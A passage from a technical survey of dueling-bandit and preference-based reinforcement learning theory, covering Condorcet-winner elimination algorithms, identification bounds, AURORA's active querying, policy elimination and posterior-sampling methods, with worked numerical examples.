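Summing this over all n gives at most π²δ²/(3K²) for each pair. There are fewer than K²/2 pairs, so the total is below π²δ²/6, which is less than δ whenever δ is below 1/2. Every interval is therefore correct in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the winner's upper bound against any rival is at least its true probability of beating that rival, which is above 1/2, so the algorithm never removes the winner.

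The proof uses no ordering of the options and no scores, only the existence of a Condorcet winner. (In a cycle, which option survives is largely a matter of luck.)

Suppose there are three options, the learner has compared each pair 1,000 times, and δ = 0.05. Then t = 3,000 and the half-width is

√(log(3 × 3,000/0.05)/1,000) = √(12.1/1,000) ≈ 0.11.

An option that has won 38% of its comparisons with a rival has an upper bound of 0.49, so the algorithm removes it. An option that has won 40% has an upper bound of 0.51, so the algorithm keeps it. If its win rate stays at 40%, the algorithm will remove it after about 1,230 comparisons of each pair.

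### Regret and the factor of K

Number the options so that the winner is option 1, write Δ_i for the gap by which it beats option i, and sort the others so that Δ_2 is the smallest gap and Δ_K the largest. Saha and Gaillard prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ K²/2 + 4 Σ (i − 1) log(KT/δ)/Δ_i,

where the sum runs from i = 2 to K.

The bound follows from how many comparisons an option can take part in before it is removed. When the intervals are correct, option i's upper bound against the winner is at most 1/2 − Δ_i plus two half-widths. Option i can therefore survive only while the half-width is at least Δ_i/2, so it is removed after about 4 log(KT/δ)/Δ_i² comparisons with the winner. Since the counts are nearly equal, it has by then been compared about as often with every other surviving candidate. The proof assigns the regret of each comparison to whichever of the two options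 has the larger gap. Option i is then assigned comparisons with at most i − 1 opponents, and each comparison adds at most Δ_i to the regret.

The known lower bound, which *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* extends to comparisons of several options at once, is of order Σ log T/Δ_i and lacks the factor i − 1. Comparing option i with the winner would be enough to remove option i, but a learner that doesn't know the winner spreads its comparisons over all the candidates.

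Saha and Gaillard describe the difference as a factor of K, though it is often smaller. If the winner among ten options beats each of the others by 0.1, the sum in the upper bound is 450 and the sum in the lower bound is 90, so the factor is five. If there are four options and the winner beats the others by 0.01, 0.2 and 0.2, the sums are 125 and 110. The near-tied option stays in the list longer than the other two losing options and is mostly compared with the winner, and those comparisons are useful. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the factor never exceeds K/2, because the largest multipliers always apply to the largest gaps.

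Saha and Gaillard report that they could not remove the factor with this style of analysis. Their second algorithm, Versatile-DB, removes it without eliminating any options. Two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm each choose one of the two options, x and y, and a copy records a loss of 1 when its option is beaten. The two losses always add up to 1. If each copy had instead played the winner against the other's choice, their expected losses would have added up to 2 − P(1,x) − P(1,y). The difference, P(1,x) + P(1,y) − 1, is twice the regret of the round. A regret bound for the bandit algorithm therefore gives a regret bound for comparisons, as long as it holds when the opponent keeps changing. The resulting bound, of order Σ log T/Δ_i, applies to average regret, and Versatile-DB does not output a winner.

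### Earlier algorithms and what they assumed

Older elimination algorithms assumed much more about the preferences. Interleaved Filter, which Yue and colleagues proposed in 2009, compares a current favourite with the remaining options. It drops any option that the favourite reliably beats, and replaces the favourite when another option reliably beats it. The analysis assumes a full ordering of the options, strong stochastic transitivity, and the *stochastic triangle inequality*, under which the gap between the first and third of three ordered options is at most the sum of the gaps between neighbouring options. According to Bengs and colleagues, the algorithm's expected regret is of order K log T/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the winner's smallest gap.

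In 2011 Yue and Joachims relaxed the transitivity assumption with Beat-the-Mean. This algorithm takes the option with the fewest comparisons so far, compares it with a randomly chosen remaining option, and removes an option when its average win rate is clearly below another's. The relaxed assumption applies only to triples that include the winner. If the winner i beats j and j beats k, the gap between i and k may be smaller than the other two gaps by a factor of up to γ. But the regret bound includes a factor of γ⁷, which is ten million for the three-option matrix from the survey by Bengs and colleagues, where γ is 0.50/0.05 = 10.

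The relative upper confidence bound algorithm (RUCB), published by Zoghi and colleagues in 2014, assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. It never removes an option permanently. In each round, it lists the options whose upper bounds on the probability of beating each rival are all at least 1/2, picks one at random, and compares it with the rival that has the highest upper bound against it. RUCB's guarantee holds at every time T, whereas Interleaved Filter and Beat-the-Mean need to know T in advance.

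Bengs and colleagues give RUCB's regret as K² + K log T, with constants that depend on the gaps. Saha and Gaillard point out that those constants include 1/Δ_min², while their own elimination algorithm has a factor of 1/Δ_min. For a smallest gap of 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and 100. MergeRUCB, a later variant of RUCB, removes the K² term by working through the options in small batches and merging the batches as options drop out. Its analysis assumes that at most a third of the options are uninformative, meaning they lose to all the others and reveal nothing about them.

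### The cost of naming the winner

A regret bound also limits how many comparisons it takes to identify the winner, since a learner with low regret must eventually choose the winner most of the time. *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) calculates that Versatile-DB's regret bound implies the winner can be identified after about (1/Δ_min) Σ 1/Δ_i comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.

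Their own algorithm, MidSearch, needs about

log(1/δ) Σ 1/Δ_i²

comparisons, again up to logarithms. Suppose a winner beats one option by 0.01 and 98 others by 0.2. Setting the logarithms aside, the calculation from regret gives 59,000 comparisons and MidSearch's formula gives 12,450.

MidSearch keeps one list of possible winners and one list of opponents, and halves them in turn. To halve the list of possible winners, it looks for an opponent that beats most of them. For each opponent, it estimates roughly the median win rate of the possible winners against that opponent, using a random sample whose size doesn't depend on the length of the list. It then chooses the opponent with the lowest estimate, measures every possible winner against it, and keeps the better half. The Condorcet winner stays on the list because it wins at least half the time against any opponent, while at least half the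 list wins less than half the time against the chosen one.

Earlier algorithms reached the same rate only by assuming an ordering, strong stochastic transitivity, and the triangle inequality. For the case without those assumptions, Maiti and colleagues cite a previous bound by Haddenhorst and colleagues that grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap between any two options. Under that bound, a near-tie between two options that are far from the best could make the whole problem appear to need many comparisons.

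Even so, adding up the winner's own gaps can greatly overstate what a learner has to pay. Suppose option 1 beats options 2 and 3 by 0.2 each and option 4 by only 0.01. The sum is

1/0.2² + 1/0.2² + 1/0.01² = 25 + 25 + 10,000 = 10,050,

and almost all of it comes from option 4. But if option 4 also loses to option 2 by 0.3, the learner can rule it out for 1/0.3², or about 11, and the total falls to 61.

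Saha and Gaillard's algorithm already uses such losses, because a defeat by any one candidate is enough to remove an option. Suppose the remaining pairs are tied, δ = 0.05, and the observed win rates match the true probabilities. The algorithm then removes option 4 after about 120 comparisons of each pair and options 2 and 3 after about 290, which takes about 1,200 comparisons in total. If option 4 were tied with option 2, separating option 4 from option 1 would take about 164,000 comparisons.

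This saving relies on the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists, because ruling out options 2, 3 and 4 identifies option 1 only if some option beats all the others. If option 4 beat option 1 by 0.01, there would be no Condorcet winner, but the learner would still name option 1. Comparing option 1 directly with every rival would reveal the problem, but it would again require the 10,000 comparisons.

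### Finding useful opponents on a long list

Comparing every pair works well for four options, but on a long list a learner has to find the opponents that beat the weak options without trying every pair.

In *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems*, Karnin (2016) has the learner first explore to find a candidate winner, then verify it at the required error probability δ. Karnin shows that when δ is very low, identifying the winner is essentially as easy as verifying it. The number of comparisons needed for verification is log(1/δ) times the sum of 1/(largest loss)² over every option except the winner. In the four-option example, that sum is 61.

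However, Saad and colleagues note that the exploration part of Karnin's bound, which doesn't depend on δ, grows at least as fast as K². If all gaps are similar and K = 1,000, this part is about 1,000 times K, while the verification part is log(1/δ) times K. Verification therefore dominates only when log(1/δ) exceeds about 1,000, and at δ = 0.05 log(1/δ) is about 3.

Saad and colleagues let the learner settle for a good opponent instead of the best one. Take an option i that isn't the winner and rank its losses from largest to smallest. Let g_i be the size of the loss in position s_i, so that s_i opponents beat option i by at least g_i. The total cost then has two parts:

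certification = Σ log(1/δ)/g_i²

exploration = Σ K/(s_i g_i²) + max K log(1/δ)/(s_i g_i²).

The sums and the maximum run over all options except the winner. *Certification* is the number of comparisons needed to confirm each loss once the learner has found which opponent to use. *Exploration* is the number needed to find that opponent. If s_i of the K options are strong enough, a random search has to try about K/s_i options, and it takes about 1/g_i² comparisons to recognise a loss of size g_i.

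Suppose an option on a list of 1,000 loses by 0.4 to one opponent and by 0.2 to 100 others. If we look for the single strongest opponent, the exploration term is about 6,250 and the certification term, at δ = 0.05, is about 19. If we accept any of the 101, the terms are about 250 and 75, and their total is roughly a twentieth as large. These figures leave out the term with the maximum. Looking for the strongest opponent is better only at astronomically small error probabilities, where the certification term dominates.

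The maximum appears because Saad and colleagues want a number of comparisons that suffices in all but a fraction δ of runs. Luck largely averages out over many searches, but a single long search for the hardest option's opponent can exceed the budget by itself. Karnin's bound is on the average number of comparisons, which rare long runs barely affect. When δ is tiny, the two kinds of guarantee can differ by a factor as large as K.

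The algorithm of Saad and colleagues, FC-CWI, doesn't need to know the gaps or the best choice of s_i. It starts with a guess at the number of comparisons and divides them among the candidates. Each candidate's score has two parts:

- *A strong-opponent score.* The algorithm searches the whole list for an option that beats the candidate by a wide margin, then estimates the margin with fresh comparisons. The search includes options it has already removed, since a poor option may still be the best evidence against another. Only a loss counts, so a positive estimate scores zero.
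- *A weak-opponent score.* The algorithm estimates a value between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter of the candidate's gaps against the other candidates. This value is typically negative for many inferior options and positive for the winner. It protects a winner that is nearly tied with one rival but clearly ahead of most others.

The algorithm adds the two scores, removes the lowest-scoring eighth of the candidates and repeats until one is left, which takes 40 rounds with 1,000 options. It accepts the remaining option if fresh comparisons show that it beats every other option, or if the scores at the cut-off were clearly negative in every round. Otherwise, it doubles the number of comparisons and starts again.

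Saad and colleagues prove that the total number of comparisons is, up to logarithmic factors, at most the smaller of two quantities: MidSearch's sum over the winner's gaps, and the number of comparisons needed for exploration plus certification at the best choice of the s_i. The hidden factors are not small, and include a sixth power of a logarithm. In the second quantity, when δ is fixed and K is large, each inferior option contributes K divided by the sum of its squared losses. An option that loses moderately to many opponents can therefore take as few comparisons to expose as one that loses heavily to a few.

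Maiti and colleagues call MidSearch near-optimal, citing a lower bound by Haddenhorst and colleagues that they take to equal the sum over the winner's gaps. Saad and colleagues show that the bound depends on each option's *largest* loss, which equals its loss to the winner under strong stochastic transitivity but not in general. In the four-option example, the lower bound is 61, while the sum over the winner's gaps is 10,050.

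That lower bound covers certification. For exploration, Saad and colleagues construct a new one by shuffling each option's losses among its opponents, so that the sizes of the losses stay the same but the learner doesn't know in advance which opponents beat it. For any algorithm that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a problem with the same winner, the same s_i and the same g_i on which, with probability at least δ, the algorithm uses as many comparisons as the exploration and certification terms together, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm may therefore do better on a particular matrix, but none can do substantially better across all such arrangements.

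In their simulations, FC-CWI usually needed the fewest comparisons. In one test with 128 options and δ = 0.1, the winner beat every rival by 0.05, while each other option had gaps of 0.3 with a fifth of its opponents and tied with the rest. The median number of comparisons over ten trials was 1.95 million for FC-CWI, 4.00 million for Karnin's method and 8.42 million for MidSearch, and none returned the wrong option. Saad and colleagues used this problem to tune one constant in each algorithm, then kept those constants fixed. With 64 options, Karnin's method became competitive as the large gaps grew, but the number of comparisons it needed rose much faster than FC-CWI's when the list grew from 100 to 900 options.

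The tests did not include the simple rule of comparing every pair equally often. A rough calculation suggests that this rule would need about two million comparisons on the 128-option problem, close to the number FC-CWI needs. The more elaborate search should need fewer comparisons than this rule on longer lists, because the number of pairs grows with the square of K.

FC-CWI also did well under a Bradley–Terry model, where it has the same theoretical rate as MidSearch because the winner is every option's strongest opponent. With 200 options at one level of difficulty, FC-CWI needed about 840,000 comparisons and MidSearch needed about 5.3 million, reaching the limit of 7 million in one of five runs. The sixfold difference must come from constants and logarithmic factors, which are left out of the theoretical rates.

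### Continuous options

If the options are settings of a continuous parameter, there are infinitely many and a learner cannot test them all. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes LOG-DUELLI, a method that removes whole regions at once. Each option is a point in a d-dimensional cube and has a hidden score, and the scores of two points differ by at most the distance between them. The probability of a preference is a smooth function of the difference in scores, such as the logistic curve. LOG-DUELLI therefore assumes a reward model in the broad sense, although it never estimates the scores.

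In each round, the algorithm compares everything with one *reference option*. It divides the space into smaller cubes and tests a cube with edge r by drawing 16 log(T/δ)/r² random points from it and comparing each with the reference. The average result estimates the gap between any point in the cube and the reference, with an error of at most r(1 + Γ). The r term allows for noise and the Γr term for variation within the cube, where Γ is the steepest slope of the curve (1/4 for the logistic). If the estimate is more than 2r(1 + Γ) below the best result of the previous round, the algorithm removes the cube. Otherwise it splits the cube and tests the pieces. The next reference comes from the best cube at the finest level.

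The winner survives because no point has a larger true gap against a fixed reference. The best estimate can therefore exceed the estimate for the winner's cube by at most the combined error of the two estimates, which is no more than 2r(1 + Γ).

This argument requires both estimates to use the same reference, and the algorithm as printed does not ensure that. It stores the previous round's best result, measured against the old reference, and subtracts from it the results measured against the new one. Suppose the best cube beat the old reference by 0.15 and supplied a new reference that the winner beats by only 0.02. The winner's cube now scores about 0.02, which is 0.13 below the stored result. With the logistic curve, the algorithm removes a cube of edge 1/32 once it falls 0.08 behind, so it could discard the winner. Measuring the previous best cube again, against the new reference, would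 restore the proof that the winner survives.

Sharma and colleagues' regret bound relies on the same step. The bound is of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)), up to logarithms, where z is the *zooming dimension*. This measures how quickly the number of small cubes needed to cover the nearly optimal options grows as the cubes shrink. For z = 1, the bound grows as T^(2/3), matching the best possible rate for a learner that observes noisy scores directly.

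The guarantee concerns very long runs. With one parameter between 0 and 1 and the logistic curve, hidden scores differ by at most 1, and no cube can fall far enough behind to be removed until its edge is 1/16. For T = 1 million and δ = 0.05, testing all sixteen cubes of that size takes about 1.1 million comparisons, so the run would end before the algorithm finished testing them.

Comparing every region with one reference also fails for general preferences, even when a Condorcet winner exists. When preferences come from hidden scores, the best option beats the reference by the most. In the matrix from the survey by Bengs and colleagues, option 1 is the Condorcet winner, but option 2 beats option 3 by far more than option 1 does. If option 3 were the reference, a rule that kept only the options with the best results against it would remove option 1.

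## Theory: removing actions and policies with a general function class

On an unstructured list, a learner has to compare an option at least once before removing it. With a class of preference functions, the learner can also remove options that no judge has seen. Results on one pair rule out some of the functions, and the learner removes an option once no remaining function ranks it best.

### Asking only when the candidates differ

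*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in an algorithm called AURORA. In each round the learner sees a context, shows two of K options, and decides whether to ask the judge which one it prefers. The learner has to keep both its regret and its number of queries low, and poor options add regret even when it doesn't ask. The contexts may arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary.

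AURORA repeats four steps:

1. It forms a confidence set of the functions that fit the answers so far.
2. For each function in the set, it finds the option that is best in the current context. These options form the candidate set.
3. If there is only one candidate, it shows that option in both places and asks nothing.
4. If there are several, it draws two of them at random and asks for a comparison.

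When only one candidate remains, it is safe to play, because with probability at least 1 − δ the true function never leaves the confidence set and the best option is therefore always a candidate. The functions left in the set may still disagree about how often that option wins, but this doesn't affect the choice.

AURORA builds its confidence set from the predictions of an *online regression oracle*, a routine that predicts each result before seeing it and then updates, so the set differs slightly from the least-squares version described earlier. A function stays in the set if the squared differences between its predictions and the oracle's, summed over all past queries, total at most β. The value of β depends on how much worse the oracle predicts than the best function in the class. For a finite class of N functions, this excess loss is of order log N.

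### Three functions and two contexts

Suppose an app recommends soup, salad or curry for lunch, and the contexts are hot days and cold days. The class contains three functions.

| | Function A | Function B | Function C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot day: salad beats soup | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Hot day: salad beats curry | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Hot day: soup beats curry | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Cold day: soup beats salad | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
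| Cold day: soup beats curry | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Cold day: salad beats curry | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Suppose A is the true function and the first days are hot. Salad is best under A and C, and soup is best under B, so the app asks people to choose between salad and soup. As in the earlier example, B is off by 0.3 on this pair, so with the sharper least-squares radius it leaves the set after 91 comparisons. C stays in the set because it is off by only 0.1.

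On the first cold day, soup is best under both A and C, so the app recommends it without asking for a comparison. Curry was a cold-day candidate only because of B. The hot-day comparisons of salad with soup removed B, which eliminated curry even though nobody had compared it with anything. A and C still disagree about whether salad or curry comes second on cold days, but this doesn't affect the recommendation.

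Skipping queries this way is safe only under realizability, which means that the true function is in the class. If people preferred curry on cold days but agreed with A on hot days, the true function would not be in the class. The app would still remove B, recommend soup on every cold day, and never ask a question that could reveal the mistake. A learner that queries in every round would at least keep collecting evidence that its model is wrong.

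### Two ways of choosing what to show

When several candidates remain, AURORA draws the pair by one of two rules. The first draws both options uniformly from the candidate set, which explores as much as possible. (The draws are independent, so with two candidates half of the queries compare an option with itself.) In each round with a query, AURORA also takes the width of the confidence set at the pair of candidates where it is largest, and adds it to a running total. This total bounds the regret from each of the two positions. Once the total reaches √(KT/β), AURORA switches to a more cautious rule for the remaining rounds.

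The cautious rule is called *inverse gap weighting*. If the preferences come from scores, an option that is predicted to fall short of the best by g is drawn with probability

1/(K + γg),

and the predicted best option gets the remaining probability. With K = 3 and γ = 100, an option with a predicted shortfall of 0.2 appears about 4% of the time, and one with a shortfall of 0.01 appears 25% of the time.

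Without scores, there is no single shortfall to put into the formula. The learner instead looks for probabilities p that satisfy

Σ_b f(a,b) p(b) + 2/(γ p(a)) ≤ 5K/γ

for every candidate a. Here f(a,b) runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a is predicted to beat b. The first term is a's average advantage over the mixture, and the second becomes large when a is rare. An option can therefore be rare only if it does badly against the mixture. Sekhari and colleagues take this rule from an earlier algorithm by Saha and Krishnamurthy, and suitable probabilities always exist.

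With probabilities chosen this way, the expected regret of each option shown is at most γ/4 times the average squared error of the prediction, plus 5K/γ. The squared errors add up to roughly β over the whole run, so setting γ = √(KT/β) makes both terms of the total regret bound of order √(KTβ).

### What transitivity is for

Sekhari and colleagues assume that every function in the class is transitive, so that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. This rules out cycles, but it is much weaker than the Bradley–Terry model because it doesn't restrict the size of the gaps. For example, the matrix from the survey by Bengs and colleagues is transitive, although no set of scores can reproduce it.

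The assumption guarantees that each function has a best option in each context, which is necessary to define the candidate set. The elimination argument requires nothing more, so a cycle among options that all lose to the best one would be harmless, but a cycle at the top would leave some function with no option to add to the set. Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm does not require transitivity, but it requires a comparison in every round.

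### Bounds on regret and queries

Let Δ be the smallest gap between the best option and any other option, over all contexts, and let d be the eluder dimension of the class at scale Δ. Up to logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

regret ≤ min{√(KTβ), K²β²d/Δ}

queries ≤ min{T, K³β³d²/Δ²}.

The terms containing Δ come from two facts about candidates. Suppose a is a candidate because some function f in the confidence set ranks it best, while the true best option is a*. Under f, a* beats a at most half the time. If a* actually beats a with probability 1/2 + g, then f and the true function differ by at least g on this pair. Both functions are in the set, so its width on this pair is at least g. The regret from showing a candidate is therefore at most the width.

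If there are two or more candidates, at least one is not a* and loses to a* by at least Δ, so the width is at least Δ in every round in which the learner asks. The eluder dimension limits how often the pair shown can have a width that large. Under uniform sampling, the learner draws any particular pair of candidates with probability at least 1/K², which introduces a factor of K². Summing the widths from Δ upwards gives regret of order K²βd/Δ, as long as the learner never switches to the cautious rule.

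The learner never switches if the run is long enough, because the total width stays below the switching point √(KT/β) whenever T exceeds a multiple of K³β³d²/Δ². In shorter runs the learner may switch, but it can't make more than T queries, so the same expression bounds the number of queries. These shorter runs are the source of the squared eluder dimension in the query bound, and Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis would reduce it.

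The lunch example shows how long a run the theorem needs. With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the theoretical β is at least 739 on the scale from −1 to 1, where every difference in probability counts double. Removing function B then takes more than 2,000 comparisons of salad with soup, compared with 91 under the sharper radius. If the first days are all hot, the algorithm switches to the cautious rule after at most 11 queries. The proof requires more than 10¹⁶ rounds to guarantee that this switch never happens. How the bounds depend on the gap is informative, but the constants are useless for planning a study.

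A single smallest gap is also a demanding assumption, because one context with a near-tie makes Δ tiny. AURORA doesn't need to know Δ, and a second theorem replaces it with a count. If T_ε rounds have contexts in which the best option leads by no more than ε, regret is at most of order

T_ε β + K²β²d/ε

for whichever ε makes the sum smallest. A few near-ties then do little damage to the bound. In practice they may still waste queries, because the rule asks whenever there is more than one candidate, even if the choice between them hardly matters.

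No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Sekhari and colleagues show that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some problem. Any algorithm that always keeps regret to that order must also make a number of queries proportional to T on some problem with a gap of √(K/T). Active querying therefore reduces the number of queries only on easier problems.

### Choices that lead to further choices

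In many tasks, an action changes the situation the learner faces next. If a robot turns left, for example, it has different options a second later. Researchers usually divide such tasks into episodes of H steps. At each step the learner sees the current *state*, takes an action, and moves to a new state with probabilities it does not know. The sequence of states and actions is called a *trajectory*.

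Sekhari and colleagues treat each step as a separate comparison problem. They run H copies of AURORA, one for each step, and ask an expert to compare two actions in the current state. They assume that the expert prefers the action that would lead to more reward if the expert took over afterwards. The bounds are those of AURORA multiplied by H, with an amount subtracted from the regret bound when the expert's own policy can be improved. The learner can therefore outperform the expert, since people may recognise a better action that they would not have chosen themselves.

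This requires a judge who can foresee the consequences of a single action. Comparing two complete attempts is often easier, and Chen and colleagues designed their algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning, for such comparisons. The learner now chooses among policies, which may base each action on everything that has happened in the episode. In each round the learner runs two policies once each, and an overseer picks the better trajectory. P(π,ρ) is the probability that a trajectory from policy π beats one from policy ρ.

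### Keeping every policy that might be unbeaten

The learner must estimate both the preference function and the transition probabilities, which determine the trajectories a policy will produce. Chen and colleagues use a least-squares confidence set for each. For the transitions, the regression predicts the average value of some function of the next state. The algorithm chooses the function whose predicted average differs most across the plausible transition models, because there is no reward for estimating future reward, the function ordinary reinforcement learning would use. The *transition width* of a state and action is the size of that difference, and the transition width of a trajectory is the sum over its steps.

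For two policies, let U(π,ρ) be the total uncertainty about a comparison between them. It is the width of the preference confidence set for their two trajectories plus the transition width of each trajectory, averaged over the trajectories that the fitted model predicts. Let P̂(π,ρ) be the fitted probability that π wins. The algorithm keeps policy π if

P̂(π,ρ) + U(π,ρ) ≥ 1/2

for every other policy ρ. A policy stays, in other words, unless some rival beats it by more than the uncertainty can explain. Of all the pairs of policies it has kept, the algorithm runs the pair with the largest U.

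Suppose a robot carries a tray, and earlier comparisons show that a trajectory with a spill beats one without 10% of the time. Two trajectories without a spill are equally good. The fitted model predicts that an untried policy will spill on 80% of its runs, while a familiar rival never spills. The untried policy's predicted win rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Adding a preference width of 0.05 and a transition width of 0.10 for each of the two trajectories gives 0.43, which is below 0.5, so the algorithm removes the policy without running it. If each transition width were 0.15, the total would be 0.53 and the policy would stay.

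### Why regret grows as √T

The proof assumes that some policy π* wins at least half the time against every other policy, and that both confidence sets contain the truth. Then, for any two policies, the fitted win rate of one against the other is within U of the true win rate.

The algorithm never removes π*. For any rival ρ,

P̂(π*,ρ) + U(π*,ρ) ≥ P(π*,ρ) ≥ 1/2.

Now take any policy π that the algorithm has kept. By the rule for keeping it, P̂(π,π*) is at least 1/2 − U(π,π*), so P̂(π*,π) is at most 1/2 + U(π,π*). Moving from the fitted win rate to the true one costs at most another U, which gives

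P(π*,π) − 1/2 ≤ 2U(π,π*).

The right-hand side contains π*, which the learner cannot identify. But π* is among the policies it has kept, and it runs the most uncertain pair of those, π₁ and π₂. So U(π,π*) is at most U(π₁,π₂). Adding the shortfalls of the two policies gives

regret in the round ≤ 4U(π₁,π₂).

(The published proof has 2 in place of 4, although the four terms it adds up give 4. The difference affects only the constant.)

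Choosing the most uncertain pair therefore collects the most informative comparison and ensures that the uncertainty about the pair the learner runs is at least as large as the uncertainty about the unknown winner. If U is large, the learner may run a poor policy but learns a lot, while if U is small, both policies are nearly as good as π*.

The last step is to add up the uncertainties. The bound on the sum of widths from the earlier section applies to each confidence set, and both sums grow as √T. The published argument omits one difficulty, which is that U is an average over trajectories predicted by the fitted model, while the learner observes trajectories from the real environment. The same bound on model error covers this difference. It adds further transition widths and possibly another factor of H, but the total still grows as √T.

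Up to logarithmic factors in T, the stated result is

regret ≤ √(d_P H T log(N_P/δ)) + √(d T log(N/δ)),

where d and N are the eluder dimension and covering number of the preference functions, and d_P and N_P are those of the transition models. The number of states does not appear. When both classes are linear, with m features for the preferences and m_P for the transitions, the bound is of order m_P√(HT) + m√T.

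Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order m_P√T + m√T for the linear case, so their algorithm is within a factor of √H of the best possible, ignoring logarithms. The proof starts from a problem in which the learner runs one policy and receives a grade of 0 or 1 for the whole episode. Two such grades yield a comparison if the trajectory with the higher grade wins and a coin toss breaks ties. If the chances of a grade of 1 are g₁ and g₂, the first trajectory wins with probability (1 + g₁ − g₂)/2. Any algorithm that learns from comparisons can therefore solve the grading problem too, so the limits on that problem also apply to it.

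Comparing more than two trajectories at a time reduces only part of the regret. If the learner runs n policies per round and the overseer compares every pair, the preference term falls by a factor of √n for the same total number of trajectories. The transition term doesn't improve, because the number of observed steps is the same.

### Is there always an unbeaten policy?

Chen and colleagues assume that π* exists, extending the usual assumption in dueling bandits that a single option beats all others. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out that π* always exists, even when preferences form a cycle, because the policies may choose at random. The unbeaten policy is the von Neumann winner, such as the equal mixture of options in the three-option cycle.

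This makes Preference-based Optimistic Planning far more general than AURORA, but it also means that removing a policy doesn't rule out the actions that policy plays. In the cycle, the algorithm can remove "always play option 1" from its set of policies because option 3 beats it, but it must still be able to play option 1, since the unbeaten mixture does so a third of the time. The learner therefore has to search over mixtures as well as single options.

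The regret bound also becomes less informative, because a learner can have low regret against π* and still play policies that lose to a rival more than half the time. The mixture π* wins exactly half the time against each option in the cycle, so a learner that always plays option 1 has zero regret against it. A rival playing option 3 would still beat that learner 60% of the time.

### Why policy elimination is impractical

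The proof assumes that the learner can find every policy that passes the test and then search all pairs of them. Even a tiny problem has too many policies for this. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the step number. There are many more if policies can also depend on the past or be random.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has just as many possible policies, but an algorithm doesn't have to list them. When the total reward is a sum over steps, *dynamic programming* finds the best policy by working backwards. It picks the best action in each state at the last step, then uses the values of those actions to pick the best actions at the step before, and so on. In the example this takes 200 evaluations, one for each combination of state, action and step.

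This method does not work with preferences between whole trajectories, because the value of an action can depend on everything that came before it and on the other trajectory in the comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their algorithm computationally inefficient.

Assuming a reward at each step still leaves the problem of finding the most uncertain pair of policies, as Wu and Sun (2023) explain in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. With linear rewards, the uncertainty about two policies depends on the length, in a suitable metric, of the difference between their average feature vectors. That length isn't a sum over steps, so working backwards from the last step doesn't maximise it. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that maximising bonuses of this kind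 is intractable even when the states and actions form a small table.

AURORA has a milder version of the same problem. Its K options are easy to list, but to decide whether an option is still a candidate, it must search the confidence set for a function that ranks that option best. For a neural network, this search is a hard constrained optimisation problem. Sekhari and colleagues leave practical implementations to future work.

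### Sampling in place of elimination

Most of the computable methods since 2023 still explore where the data are inconclusive, but they don't keep a list of surviving policies. Each round, they draw one plausible reward function at random and find the best policy for it, which requires only ordinary planning. If the data still allow a reward function under which an untried policy is excellent, the learner will sometimes draw such a function and try the policy. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more alike. When the draw comes from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of beliefs given the data, the method is called *posterior sampling* or Thompson sampling.

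Wu and Sun give the first algorithm for this setting that both has a regret bound that grows more slowly than T and runs in polynomial time under the Bradley–Terry model. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. The algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood, adds Gaussian noise to the fitted reward and to its estimates of future value, and computes a policy by dynamic programming. It then compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. Comparing two trajectories from the latest policy would be less useful, because they become nearly identical as the policy converges.

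Their query rule is also easier to compute than AURORA's. The learner draws pairs of reward functions from its current distribution and measures how much they disagree, on average, about the difference in reward between the two trajectories. It queries only if this average exceeds a threshold ε, so it no longer queries when the reward functions agree that the trajectories are nearly tied.

The threshold sets the balance between regret and queries. If ε = T^(−b), with b at most 1/2, regret is of order T^(1−b) and the number of queries is of order T^(2b), ignoring other factors. For a million rounds, these expressions give 1,000 for regret and a million for queries when b = 1/2, and about 32,000 and 1,000 when b = 1/4. Sekhari and colleagues had already proved that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in its dependence on T.

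The other factors are enormous, however. The regret bound includes a term of order d^(17/2) H^(11/2), where d is now the number of features. With ten features and ten steps, that is 10¹⁴ before including another factor for the difficulty of estimating rewards. The theorem shows that polynomial-time learning is possible, but the bound is too large to be useful for predicting regret in a run of realistic length.

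For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun draw both the reward function and the transition model from the posterior. Their regret bound of order √T holds on average over problems drawn from the prior, which is a weaker guarantee than one for every problem. The hard part is computing the posterior, which practitioners usually approximate, for instance by training several models on resampled data.

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, sample a function that gives the long-run value of each action in each state, instead of a transition model, and again obtain average regret of order √T. Their posterior still uses the transition probabilities to convert these values into rewards. They assume for simplicity that these probabilities are known, but suggest estimating them by counting observed transitions. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward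 and Preference Optimization*, starts from an existing set of comparisons made by raters of varying competence, samples both rewards and transitions, and bounds the expected shortfall of the final policy.

The method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues is the closest to ordinary practice. It fits a linear Bradley–Terry reward, adds noise to it, and runs any standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. If that algorithm reliably finds nearly optimal policies, regret is of order √(κd³T) up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic curve.

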